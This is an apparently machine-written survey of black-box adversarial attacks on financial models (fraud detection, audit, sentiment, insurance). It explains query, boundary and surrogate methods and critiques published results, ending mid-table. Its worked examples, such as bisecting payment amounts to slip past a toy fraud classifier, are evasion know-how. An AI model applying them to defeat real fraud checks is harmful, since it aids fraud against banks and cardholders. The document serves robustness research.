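# Black-box adversarial attacks on fraud detection, audit, financial sentiment and insurance models

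## The models under attack and what the attacker can see and change

In a black-box adversarial attack, an attacker who cannot see inside a machine-learning model tries to make it give the answer they want. The attacker submits inputs and observes the outputs or, where that is impossible, practises on a substitute model. The subject grew out of image recognition, as did many of its methods. In 2014 researchers showed that changing the colours of some pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, could make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

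Banks, auditors, investors and insurers use other kinds of models. Some read text, and many read tabular data, which consists of rows of named fields such as an amount, a date or a customer's age. Attacks on tabular models came later. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, traces the earliest to 2018, against a detector of network intrusions, and the first general treatment to 2019. The motive for attacks in finance is money. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites worldwide losses from payment fraud of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020, though those figures include fraud that involved no attack on a model.

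### Four kinds of model

A card-fraud classifier scores how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, and the bank accepts or blocks the payment by comparing the score with a threshold. Some of the inputs come directly from the payment: the amount, the card's brand and the merchant's country. The rest are aggregated features, such as average spending over 30 days, which the bank computes from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which hand-written rules and the machine-learning model together select the payments most likely to be fraudulent for human investigators. Someone with a stolen or cloned card gains when a fraudulent payment passes as genuine.

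Audit analytics take in journal entries (the individual postings that make up a company's accounts) or whole financial statements, and return a list of unusual items or a score for the risk of misstatement. The Beneish M-score, for instance, combines ratios from the accounts into an indicator of manipulated earnings. The people who gain from fooling these tools often wrote the input themselves, such as an employee hiding a theft or the managers of a struggling company who want to report higher profits without attracting attention. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an attack that serves both of the managers' aims by raising reported earnings per share while lowering the M-score.

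Sentiment classifiers take in a headline, a company announcement or a social-media post and return a label (positive, negative or neutral), often with a degree of confidence. An investor may feed that label into a forecast or a trading rule, so a wrong label can lead to a mistaken trade. Anyone who holds a position in the security and can get text to the model could gain from an attack, and so could the company the text describes. One attack that Zeng and colleagues cover alters a few bytes of a headline so that a trading system ignores good news.

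Insurers use models for underwriting, pricing and claims. An underwriting model takes in an application and returns a decision to accept it, refuse it or refer it to a person. A pricing model takes in much the same data and returns a premium. A claims model takes in the claim and the policy's history and returns a payout or a fraud score. Applicants gain from being placed in a lower risk class, while claimants, or the garage or clinic that bills on their behalf, gain from being paid without an investigation. When the output is an amount of money, such as a premium or payout, the attacker doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, and any reduction in the premium or increase in the payout is a partial success.

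### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for the original record, f(x) for the model's answer and x′ for the altered record. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with x′ ∈ F(x),

where the new answer is one the attacker wants. F(x) is the feasible set: every record that obeys the rules of the domain and that the attacker could actually bring about, starting from x. Most of the difficulty in finance sits inside F.

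Image research defines F as the set of all x′ whose distance from x is below a small number ε. The distance is usually an Lp norm. L0 counts the altered fields, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. This works reasonably well for images because a small change to the pixels doesn't change what the picture shows. It fails for tables, as Dyrmishi and colleagues show with a loan application. Switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field, the smallest possible change under L0, but it describes a riskier applicant whom the lender would be right to refuse. Fields in a table can also depend on each other. If total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, an attacker who lowers one figure has to adjust another to match.

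For fraud detection, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, start from a real fraud t that the model catches, M(t) = 1, and look for a vector of changes p such that M(t + p) = 0. The model M labels a payment as fraud when its score exceeds a threshold τ. Because genuine payments far outnumber frauds, scores tend to be low and banks set τ far below one half. If τ is 0.05 and altering a payment lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.30, an attack program that assumes a threshold of 0.5, as image tools do, will stop there and report success, but the bank will still block the payment. The first trials went badly for this reason, until Cartella and colleagues built the true threshold into the algorithms.

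An untargeted attack tries to cause any error, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific one. The two differ only when the model has more than two classes. For a pricing model, the condition for success is f(x′) ≤ f(x) − δ, where δ is a saving large enough to be worth the effort.

All of this describes evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to a model already in use. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, or the updates to the model, so that it learns something the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the training labels cut a detector's recall (the share of frauds it catches) from 88% to 47%. For card payments, though, Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that evasion is the more immediate danger. They reasoned that outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and that even many fraudsters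 working in parallel would struggle to inject enough payments to matter among the huge number a bank processes every day.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore calculate which small change moves the score furthest. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has only a substitute model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model without its parameters, or the training data.

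For each query, the attacker sees either a score or only a decision. With score feedback, an attacker who lowers the payment amount and sees the score fall from 0.62 to 0.55 knows the change helped, even though the bank would still block the payment. With decision-only feedback, the attacker sees "block" both times and learns almost nothing until the decision changes. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can submit before cost, time or detection ends the attack.

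An attacker who cannot query the target, or prefers not to, can train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and attack that instead. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of examples that fool the target among those that already fooled the surrogate. If 40 attempts out of 100 fool the surrogate and 36 of these also fool the target, the transfer rate is 90%, but only 36% of the attempts have succeeded. Mimicry is cruder and needs no model. The attacker studies a sample of genuine records and produces fraudulent ones that resemble them statistically. The sample doesn't need labels, because fraud is so rare that almost any batch of payments consists mainly of genuine ones.

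### Three situations that papers call "black box"

The term "black box" refers to what the attacker cannot see. It doesn't specify how often the attacker may query the model or what each query costs, and published attacks differ widely on this.

In many experiments, only computing time limits the number of queries, because researchers train the model on a public dataset and run it on their own computer. A real service may allow nearly as many if it answers every query without consequences for the sender, but rate limits and monitoring for suspicious query patterns make heavy querying harder.

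Elsewhere each query puts something at risk, most clearly in card fraud. Lunghi and colleagues (2025) point out that a fraudster can test the classifier only by attempting a fraudulent payment, and a wrong guess can lose them one of a limited number of cards. The bank also retrains its model as spending habits and fraud patterns change, so a weakness that takes a long time to find may be gone before the fraudster can use it. The fraudster therefore has to make money early while still learning, a problem known as the exploration–exploitation trade-off. The relevant measure is total successes from the first payment onward, and a method that needs a long run of refusals before its first success does badly on it, even if it eventually works well.

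In the remaining situation, the attacker sends no queries and works entirely on a surrogate, so data is the scarce resource. Surrogates for fraud detection generally need labelled payments. Lunghi and colleagues consider these hard to get, but note that old data or data from another institution may work if the patterns are similar enough. Surrogates for text models seem easier to build, because news and language models are public. A company facing an audit is probably in this situation too, since auditors don't normally give clients a risk score for each draft of the accounts.

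The labels used in the literature do not reflect these differences. Dyrmishi and colleagues list seven attacks from five finance papers and classify them all as query-based black-box attacks. Three of the seven come from Cartella and colleagues, who assume that the attacker has the training set, builds a surrogate model from it and tests altered payments on the surrogate before submitting them to the real system. Under Dyrmishi and colleagues' own definitions, access to the training data makes an attack grey-box. Zeng and colleagues group attacks on deployed financial models into four categories and describe the access in three of them as white-box or mainly white-box. They consider black-box attacks feasible through transfer or by imitating the target's behaviour, but they discuss FRAUD-RLA, an attack that learns only from accept-or-block answers, in one of those three categories. A tester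 therefore has to read how each experiment obtained its answers.

The papers disagree about how much knowledge to grant the attacker. Security engineers have long held that a system should not rely on secrecy, because secrets leak. Cartella and colleagues follow this rule and assume the attacker has the training set, because each layer of a system should be safe even if another fails. Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker could in principle find out anything, but doubt that anyone could do so on the scale needed to threaten a payment system. Their attacker knows how the bank constructs its features and roughly what kind of model it uses, but not the trained weights, which change anyway. I would not call either assumption wrong, because they suit different purposes. A bank that wants to know what happens after a data leak should assume the attacker has the training set, but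 a bank estimating how much it could lose to ordinary card thieves should not.

### One card payment, field by field

Lunghi and colleagues divide a transaction into three parts, x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩. The attacker sets the controllable features x_c, such as the amount. The attacker can see but not change the known features x_k, such as the card number, and cannot see the unknown features x_u, such as the history of earlier payments. The attacker looks at x_k, chooses x_c and submits the payment. The bank then fills in x_u and returns f(x), which is 0 for accept and 1 for block. The payment goes through only if the hand-written rules and the machine-learning model both accept it.

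Take a fraudster who uses a stolen card to buy headphones online. The values below are invented.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €180 | The fraudster chooses it | Controllable |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:20 | The fraudster chooses it | Controllable |
| Merchant | Electronics shop | The fraudster chooses where to buy | Controllable |
| Merchant's country | Belgium | It follows from the merchant | Controllable only by changing merchant |
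| Card number and brand | As on the card | The issuing bank set them | Known |
| Average payment on the card, last 30 days | €40 | The bank computes it | Unknown |
| Payments on the card, last 24 hours | 0 | The bank computes it | Unknown |
| Share of recent payments at this terminal that proved fraudulent | 2% | The bank computes it | Unknown |

The €180 is 4.5 times the card's usual payment, which may well look suspicious. On another stolen card, whose owner usually spends €200 at a time, the same purchase from the same shop would be slightly below average. A fraudster who tries both cards and sees one payment blocked and the other accepted cannot tell whether the problem was the amount or the first card. Repeated attempts can reveal an average, the probability that f(x_c, x_k, x_u) = 0 for a given choice of x_c across the histories of the stolen cards.

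An attacker can partly influence aggregated features. Suppose the €40 average comes from nine payments totalling €360. If the bank accepts the €180 headphones payment and counts it, the average rises to €540 ÷ 10 = €54, and a second payment of €180 is only 3.3 times the average. But the count for the last 24 hours has also risen from 0 to 1, which may make that second payment look more suspicious. To control these figures deliberately, the fraudster would have to know both the formula and the nine earlier payments. Lunghi and colleagues think that most fraudsters don't, and cite earlier research in which fraudsters' first payment with a newly stolen card seemed unaffected by the owner's earlier spending.

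Which group a field belongs to depends on the attacker. In earlier attacks on BankSealer, a fraud-detection engine, the fraudster was assumed to have malware on the victim's device that could read past payments, so the card's history was known instead of unknown. Features computed per terminal would still be hidden from this fraudster, unless they also controlled the terminal.

Attackers of the other models also control some inputs and not others, but the proportions are very different. Someone who writes a press release controls every word of it but not the other news that reaches the model that day. A manager who falsifies accounts controls many of the entries and knows most of the rest, which is a far stronger position than a card thief's. An insurance applicant controls the answers on the form, but the insurer may look up past claims itself.

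### Whether an altered record has to look normal

Image attacks aim to be imperceptible, and researchers disagree about whether attacks on financial records need to be. Cartella and colleagues think they do, because fraud-detection systems often include people who inspect risky payments by hand, so an altered payment has to get past both the model and a person. People don't perceive a row of data the way they perceive a photograph, so these researchers redefine imperceptibility as few and small changes to the fields that investigators check most often. Their attack uses a weighted distance in which changes to heavily inspected fields count more. They report that, with this distance, the attack altered up to 64% fewer of those fields than the standard methods did.

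Lunghi and colleagues reply, in the 2025 paper, that investigators see only the few most suspicious payments. They never see a payment that the automatic checks accept, so deceiving those checks is enough. The paper adds that a search which also tries to stay close to an original payment uses queries on a constraint that doesn't help the fraudster. Often there is no original, because a card thief picks an amount and a shop from scratch rather than disguising an existing payment.

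Much depends on what triggers human review of a record. If the only trigger is a high score from the model, I think the reply is right for card payments.

 

If the bank also inspects random samples, or every payment above some amount, appearance matters again. Cartella and colleagues measure the distance between the altered payment and the original fraud, which the model had already flagged. Staying close to a flagged fraud keeps the number of edits small, but it is weak evidence that the result resembles an honest customer's payment.

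Kireev and colleagues, whose work Dyrmishi and colleagues discuss, go further than other critics and hold that a threat is real whenever the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible record, however visible the changes. Many researchers still follow the image convention without defending it. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of the 53 studies they reviewed used an Lp norm as an objective of the attack. The reply about card payments also does not apply to every financial model. People read published accounts and news stories whatever score a model gives them, and they may notice if an altered text reads oddly.

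### How practical the published attacks are

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies containing 61 distinct attacks, which they found by searching four databases in February and March 2025 and following citations from the papers they found there. Of these attacks, 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and 6 are grey-box. For each of eight considerations that matter in real use, the reviewers counted the studies that built it into the attack or its evaluation.

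| Consideration | What it asks | Studies, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the attack change the model's answer? | 53 |
| Feasibility | Do altered records obey the domain's rules? | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Do the test data suit the threat? | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Does the attack face a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency | How much time, or how many queries, does it take? | 18 |
| Transferability | Does it work on a model other than the one attacked? | 15 |
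| Plausibility | Would the record look realistic to an expert? | 11 |
| Semantic preservation | Does the record keep its original meaning? | 6 |

The figure of 44 for feasibility somewhat overstates how well the research handles it. Only 28 studies preserve relations between fields, such as a total that must match its parts, and only 13 of them also keep values within valid ranges and formats and leave unchanged the fields an attacker cannot alter. Efficiency has a similar weakness, since studies usually measure it by running time, which hardly matters to a card thief compared with the number of blocked payments.

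The test data are often limited as well. Twelve studies use a single dataset, and some use data with no conceivable attacker, including measurements of iris flowers published in 1936. The results are also difficult to check. The review's tables mark code as public for 21 of the 61 attacks, although a sentence in its discussion reverses the proportion.

Only five of the 53 papers concern finance, and they cover fraud and credit scoring. Since 58 of the 61 attacks target classification, alone or together with another task, the review has very little on models that return an amount, such as an insurance premium. It also deliberately excludes attacks made before feature extraction. An attack on raw payments falls into this group if the bank computes the aggregates afterwards, so the review's counts may miss some of the more realistic work on card fraud. Nearly all the included studies measure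 success by the model's errors. The reviewers single out one exception, a 2020 study of credit scoring by Ghamizi and colleagues, which counted the money the bank lost.

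## How an attack searches when it sees only the model's answers

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can use its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input, to find the most effective change. Without the parameters, an attacker has to find that change another way, and the options depend on what the model returns. *GSBAK* (2025), a paper on black-box attacks against classifiers, accordingly sorts the methods into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks. A fraud model has only two classes, so its output is a single number, whereas an image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand. But a payment also has far fewer inputs to search than a photograph.

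A toy model makes the methods easy to compare. It has two inputs, the amount in euros and new_merchant, which is 1 if the cardholder has never bought from the merchant before and 0 otherwise. The model calculates

s = 0.004 × amount + 1.2 × new_merchant − 3

and blocks the payment when s is at least 0. At a new merchant it therefore blocks payments of €450 or more, and at a familiar one payments of €750 or more. The attacker wants to get the largest possible payment through at a new merchant and doesn't know the coefficients.

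### Following the score

With score feedback, the attacker can measure a slope by changing one input slightly in both directions and comparing the answers. Let f be the score, x the record, eᵢ a change of one unit in field i alone, and h a small number. The slope in field i is then roughly

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

For a payment of about €600 at a new merchant, with h = 1, the attacker submits €601 and €599. The scores are 0.604 and 0.596, so the slope is 0.008 ÷ 2 = 0.004 per euro. The average of the two scores is 0.6, and 0.6 ÷ 0.004 = 150, so the boundary is €150 lower, at €450. Two queries are enough here because the score changes linearly with the amount and we assume the attacker knows that the bank blocks at 0. If the score is nonlinear, the attacker takes a short step, measures the slope again and continues.

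Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on image classifiers from this estimate. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means minimising a function from its values alone, without its derivatives. In attacks of this type the function usually looks like

‖x′ − x‖² + c·L(x′).

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. L(x′) falls as the model's scores approach the answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

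Estimating the full gradient at every step takes a very large number of queries. Inception-v3, one of the networks that Chen and colleagues attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 inputs. At two queries per input, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds a query, this would take about an hour and a half, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore used coordinate descent, in which the program repeatedly picks one pixel value or a small batch, estimates only those slopes and changes those values. They also searched fewer dimensions and gave priority to important pixels. They report that their attack was about as effective as the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box method, and much better than earlier black-box attacks that relied on a substitute model.

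Estimating the full gradient for a payment with 30 numerical fields would take only 60 queries, but that is still a lot of attempted payments for a card thief.

An attacker can also use scores without estimating any slopes. In random search, the attacker makes a random change δ and keeps it only if it helps:

replace x with x + δ if L(x + δ) < L(x); otherwise leave x alone.

Each proposal uses one query. Starting from €600, the attacker keeps a change of −€90 because it lowers the toy score from 0.6 to 0.24, and discards a change of +€40 because it raises the score. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, is a well-known version for images. It randomly recolours square patches, which get smaller as the search goes on. Squares suit images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object or background. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary,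 so random changes to tabular data have to group fields by some other rule.

### Finding the boundary from accept or block

With decision-only feedback, payments of €601 and €599 both return "block", so the estimated slope is zero. The attacker has to find the boundary before they can learn anything from small changes. The simplest way is bisection, repeatedly halving an interval known to contain the boundary. Suppose the attacker is sure the toy bank would accept a payment close to €0 and block one of €1,600.

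| Query | Amount at a new merchant | Score, hidden from the attacker | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €800 | 1.4 | Block | €0 and €800 |
| 2 | €400 | −0.2 | Accept | €400 and €800 |
| 3 | €600 | 0.6 | Block | €400 and €600 |
| 4 | €500 | 0.2 | Block | €400 and €500 |
| 5 | €450 | 0.0 | Block | €400 and €450 |
| 6 | €425 | −0.1 | Accept | €425 and €450 |

Bisection narrows an interval of width W to W/2ⁿ after n queries. Here, six queries narrowed €1,600 to 1,600 ÷ 64 = €25, and five more would narrow it to less than a euro. However, four of the six queries ended in a block. An attacker who started at €25 and went up by €25 each time would need 18 queries to reach the same bracket, but only the last would end in a block. Bisection is better when the attacker needs to limit the total number of queries, while climbing may be better when only the number of blocks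 matters.

Bisection also requires consistent answers. If the first payment of €800 went through only because that card had an unusual history, the attacker would search only between €800 and €1,600. The next five queries (€1,200, €1,000, €900, €850 and €825) would all be blocked, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the boundary lies just above €800.

When a record has many fields, the boundary between the model's answers is a surface, and the attacker usually wants the point on it nearest to some original record. Image researchers published the Boundary Attack for this purpose in 2018, and Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright followed with HopSkipJump in 2019. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) explain in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that such attacks typically begin with a large change that already produces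 the wrong answer, then shrink it while keeping that answer. In card fraud, the search would start from a payment that the bank accepts and move towards the one the fraudster wants to make.

The Boundary Attack is a random walk. From the current accepted record xₖ, the attacker proposes

x_new = xₖ + η + α(x − xₖ),

where η is a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original x roughly unchanged, and the last term is a small step towards x. If the model still gives the wanted answer, the attacker moves to x_new. Otherwise the attacker stays at xₖ and draws another η. Many queries produce no movement, and the attacker draws the next direction without learning much from the failures.

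HopSkipJump uses the failures too. At a point z on the boundary, the attacker tries B small steps in random directions u₁, …, u_B. For each direction, φ_b is +1 if the model accepts the result and −1 if it blocks it. The average

v = (1/B) Σ φ_b·u_b

points roughly into the accepted region, since every accepted step counts in its own direction and every blocked step counts in the opposite one. The attacker moves some way along v and then bisects back towards the original record, which ideally leads to a closer point on the boundary. Then the cycle repeats. At €450 in the toy model, a step of +€5 ends in a block and a step of −€5 in acceptance, so both answers favour a lower amount. That is obvious with one field, but with thirty, v also indicates how much each field matters relative to the others.

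These attacks start from a record that already gets the wanted answer, so they have technically succeeded before the search begins. The 100% success rate that Cartella and colleagues report for their fraud versions of both attacks is therefore weak evidence that the search works well. The search moves the record closer to the original, so a more useful measure is how small the remaining change is or, for a fraudster, how large a payment still gets past the model. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular models, notes that query-efficient black-box attacks typically struggle to find minimal changes, which makes their results easier to notice than those of white-box attacks.

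### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker who can afford very few queries can use any white-box method on a surrogate f_s, since its parameters are all known. Zeng and colleagues write the problem as finding the change δ that maximises

ℓ(f_s(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the surrogate's answer is. The attacker then submits x + δ to the real model.

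An attacker who can query the target can submit many inputs and train the surrogate on the answers, which Chen and colleagues describe as the usual black-box approach before ZOO. An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on labelled data from elsewhere, which Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting. A tester should count both the queries used to train the surrogate and the final submission. Itzhakev and colleagues write that a transfer attack needs a single query to the target, but that covers only the final submission. If the attacker trained the surrogate on 5,000 of the target's own answers, the attack has used 5,001 queries.

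Researchers do not fully agree on why attacks transfer between models. Chen and colleagues mention the possible explanation that neural networks generalise strongly and behave almost linearly over short distances. Zeng and colleagues point to the data, because models trained on similar records often learn similar decision boundaries even when their designs differ.

The toy model shows how an attack can fail to transfer. Suppose the surrogate puts the boundary for new merchants at €480 instead of €450. The largest payment it accepts is just below €480, which the real bank blocks. If the attacker leaves a margin and submits €430, the payment goes through. The smallest change that gets past a surrogate is often a poor choice against the target, so an attacker who wants reliable transfer has to make a larger change, which in this case means a smaller payment.

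Whether to query the model or transfer attacks from a surrogate depends on who is searching. Itzhakev and colleagues observe that defenders have full access to their own model and can query it without limit, so query-based attacks are practical for testing and for generating training examples. A bank that runs HopSkipJump for a million queries may find weaknesses that an outsider could never find by querying, though the outsider might find some of them with a surrogate trained on leaked data.

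### Why tables are harder than images

All of these methods were designed for, or first became popular on, inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but many fields in a table can't change that way. The variable new_merchant is either 0 or 1, so there is no small h to add. Numbering a list of countries doesn't help, because the distance between country 7 and country 8 means nothing. The attacker has to try substituting whole values, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten fields with 20 possible values each allow 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, different records. Even if the attacker changes at most two of the fields, there are 16,435 alternatives to query. Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs*, class the general problem as an NP-hard knapsack problem, which means no known method solves every large case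 quickly.

Any search that measures distance has trouble when fields are on different scales. Suppose the toy bank blocks a €600 payment at a new merchant. The fraudster can get it accepted by cutting the amount by slightly more than €150, or by buying from a merchant the cardholder already uses. In L2 distance, the first option changes the amount by about 150 and the second changes the merchant field by 1, so switching merchant counts as a much smaller change. If the bank records amounts in thousands of euros, the same reduction is about 0.15, and cutting the amount becomes the smaller change. Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that L2 and L∞ make sense only when every field is numerical and on a common scale. Researchers can rescale the fields first, but their choice of scale then influences which attack counts as the smallest.

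Attacks designed for images can change any input, so Cartella and colleagues constrained ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to change only the fields an attacker can control.

Slope estimates can mislead an attacker when the model is built from decision trees, because its output changes in steps. A decision tree compares fields with thresholds and returns the same value for every record that ends up in the same group. Random forests and gradient-boosted models such as XGBoost, long among the strongest methods for tabular data, combine many such trees, so their output also changes in steps. Suppose a tree returns 0.7 for payments of €450 or more and 0.2 for smaller ones. To estimate the slope at €600 with h = 1, ZOO compares €601 with €599, gets 0.7 both times, and calculates a slope of zero. With h = 200, it compares €800 with €400 and calculates a slope of 0.5 ÷ 400 = 0.00125 per euro,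 although the output actually jumps at €450 and is flat everywhere else. Bisection can still find the €450 threshold because it only needs the model's answer to change.

An attacker can also get around the flat steps of a tree model by training a neural network as a surrogate, using its slopes to craft adversarial examples, and submitting those examples to the tree model. Itzhakev and colleagues evaluated seven attacks against tree-based models. Five are gradient attacks that rely on this kind of transfer, and the other two are the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

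### Searching only the fields that matter

An attacker can save many queries by changing only a few fields. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) suggests this should work on tree models, because adversarial examples for them tend to alter the same fairly small set of fields. Once the attacker has identified that set, constructing further examples is faster.

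Pandey, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Financial Models*, applied the idea to card fraud. As Zeng and colleagues describe the method, a neural network learns a mask of zeros and ones that marks a minimal set of fields sufficient for evasion. It tends to select fields of middling importance, which affect the model's answer but attract less scrutiny than the most important ones. The researchers then ran the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on those fields alone, using two public fraud datasets. Zeng and colleagues report that this reduced the number of queries by about 75% and the time needed to generate an attack by about half.

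A saving of 75% would cut 4,000 queries to 1,000, which helps a bank that runs many tests but does little for a card thief. To build the mask, the attacker must also learn which fields are vulnerable, which takes a collection of payments and a model to try changes on. If that model is the target, those queries count toward the total. Zeng and colleagues place the work in a category whose access they describe as mainly white-box, even though the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump themselves need only the model's decisions. The 75% is therefore the saving for an attacker who already has a good list of vulnerable fields.

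Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, make a stronger claim. They present a decision-only attack designed for tables and report that it defeats nearly every record they tried. It ranks fields with SHAP, a technique that explains a model's output by dividing it among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The attack then proceeds in stages:

1. Pick a field at random, with influential fields more likely to come up, and change it. Numbers move by a random amount and categories switch to another permitted value.
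2. Make larger changes until the label flips, keeping the last record with the old label and the first with the new one.
3. Bisect between those two records to get close to the boundary.
4. Move the fields back towards their original values one at a time, undoing any move that restores the old label.

Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five public datasets, only one of which, on credit-card approval, is financial. The models were logistic regression, a decision tree, random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost, TabPFN (a neural network pretrained for small tables) and two versions of the language model RoBERTa, one fine-tuned on the task and one not. With at most 10 iterations per record, the reported attack success rate ranged from 95.37% to 100% across all 40 combinations of model and dataset. On the credit data, XGBoost had an accuracy of 80.29% before the attack, and the attack succeeded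 95.84% of the time.

The 100% success rate against RoBERTa without fine-tuning shows very little about the security of a working model, because this model had learned so little about the task that its answers were already unreliable. It classified only 53.27% of the credit records correctly, little better than chance. On Balance-Scale, a dataset about which way a scale tips, it was right 31.85% of the time, although always answering "left" would have been right for 288 of the 625 records, or 46%.

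Kazoom and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful if the model's label differs from the true one, so a record the model already misclassifies meets that definition before the attack changes it. If the experiment included such records, 47% of the credit cases would have counted as successes against the untuned RoBERTa from the start. This matters much less for the competent models. Even if all of XGBoost's original errors on the credit data counted as successes, the attack would still have flipped about 95% of the records that XGBoost first classified correctly.

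The bigger doubts are about what the attack changes and what information it requires. The results table doesn't include the size of the changes, and large enough changes can flip almost any model's label by turning the record into a different case. Some of the new labels may be correct. In the balance-scale dataset, moving a weight can make the scale tip the other way, and in the tic-tac-toe dataset, changing a square can change who has won. A high success rate on these datasets may show only that the models respond to their inputs.

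The attack needs SHAP values, and calculating them exactly for 15 fields means considering 32,768 subsets of those fields. Approximations need far fewer subsets but still query a model many times. A fast method for trees reads the trees directly, which an outsider cannot do. The targeted version of the attack also moves each record towards the average of a group of examples from the desired class, and Kazoom and colleagues suggest taking these examples from the training data. An attacker who sees only "approve" or "refuse" has neither the SHAP values nor the training records, unless they build a surrogate model first.

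The experiment also does not establish Kazoom and colleagues' claim that the attack needs only a small number of queries. They report iterations instead of queries, and their own analysis allows several queries per field in the final stage alone. On the credit data, attacks on seven of the eight models averaged exactly 10 iterations, the maximum allowed, so no attack on those models finished early.

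## Keeping test records valid and counting successes

A borrower applies for a loan of $10,000 at 1% interest a month over 36 months. Those three figures determine the monthly instalment:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1],

where L is the amount, r the monthly rate and t the number of months. Here it comes to $332.14. Suppose an attack program lowers the amount to $9,000, leaves every other field alone, and the credit model switches from "reject" to "accept". The instalment on $9,000 should be $298.93, so a record that pairs $9,000 with $332.14 describes a loan that cannot exist. The lender's software can throw it out before the model sees it.

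An attack succeeds only if it changes the model's answer and the attacker could make the required edits to the record. A borrower, for example, can ask for less money but can't edit the number of open accounts that a credit bureau reports.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) converts such rules into penalties that a search can reduce. The rule a = b becomes the penalty |a − b|, and a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b). The impossible loan above has a penalty of |332.14 − 298.93| = 33.21, while a valid record has a penalty of 0 on every rule. The researchers' program, MoEvA2, starts from copies of the original record, recombines and mutates them, and keeps those with a low model score, a small distance from the original and a low total penalty. The search needs only the model's scores, though the researchers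 assume an attacker who also knows the model's parameters and the rules.

The test data were applications to Lending Club, a US lender whose loan data are public. Projected gradient descent, a white-box attack from image research, changed a neural network's answer for 22.20% of the applications, but none of the altered records was valid. After a solver repaired the records, 2.43% obeyed the rules, but none of those still changed the network's answer. MoEvA2, whose search takes the rules into account, produced valid records that changed the answer for 97.48% of the applications, so the rules gave almost no protection against it.

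A tester has to check that the same altered record is both valid and able to fool the model. Against a malware detector, MoEvA2 found a valid altered record for every program and a record that fooled the detector for every program, but it found a record that did both for only 39.30% of the programs.

The tester should also leave out records that the model misclassified before the attack, since they would inflate the success rate.

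### Where the rules come from

Researchers have to write the rules by hand or extract them from data. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 19 studies that explicitly enforced links between fields, of which 14 used hand-written rules and five extracted them automatically. If rules are missing, impossible records count as successes, and if the rules are too strict, they exclude attacks that would work. Relying instead on a generative model to learn to produce realistic records is risky, and the reviewers cite a study in which up to 99% of such records broke the constraints.

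In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) mined databases for rules that each name a combination of values that cannot occur together, such as more open accounts than total accounts. They judge a set of rules by its soundness (impossible records break the rules) and its completeness (real records satisfy them). They count their white-box attack on neural networks as a success only if the model errs, the record satisfies the mined rules and the changes stay within a set limit. The method tolerates a few violations in the original data, because real databases contain mistakes. Because the rules are mined from past records, they may exclude a possible loan that nobody has yet taken out.

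A newer tool, AURORA, gives doubtful records less weight instead of discarding them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests it on network intrusions. AURORA checks categories in one-hot form, where a single 1 in a row of zeros marks the chosen value, and treats a row as invalid if it has two 1s, no 1 or a fraction. But it penalises an invalid category only when the record is further from the original than a set threshold, so an invalid record close to the original keeps its full weight. The faults it lists also concern only categories, so a tester would have to add the instalment rule to catch the $9,000 loan.

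### One attack under four protocols

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of rules changes the result. They used four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Rules the benchmark checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymous mixtures |
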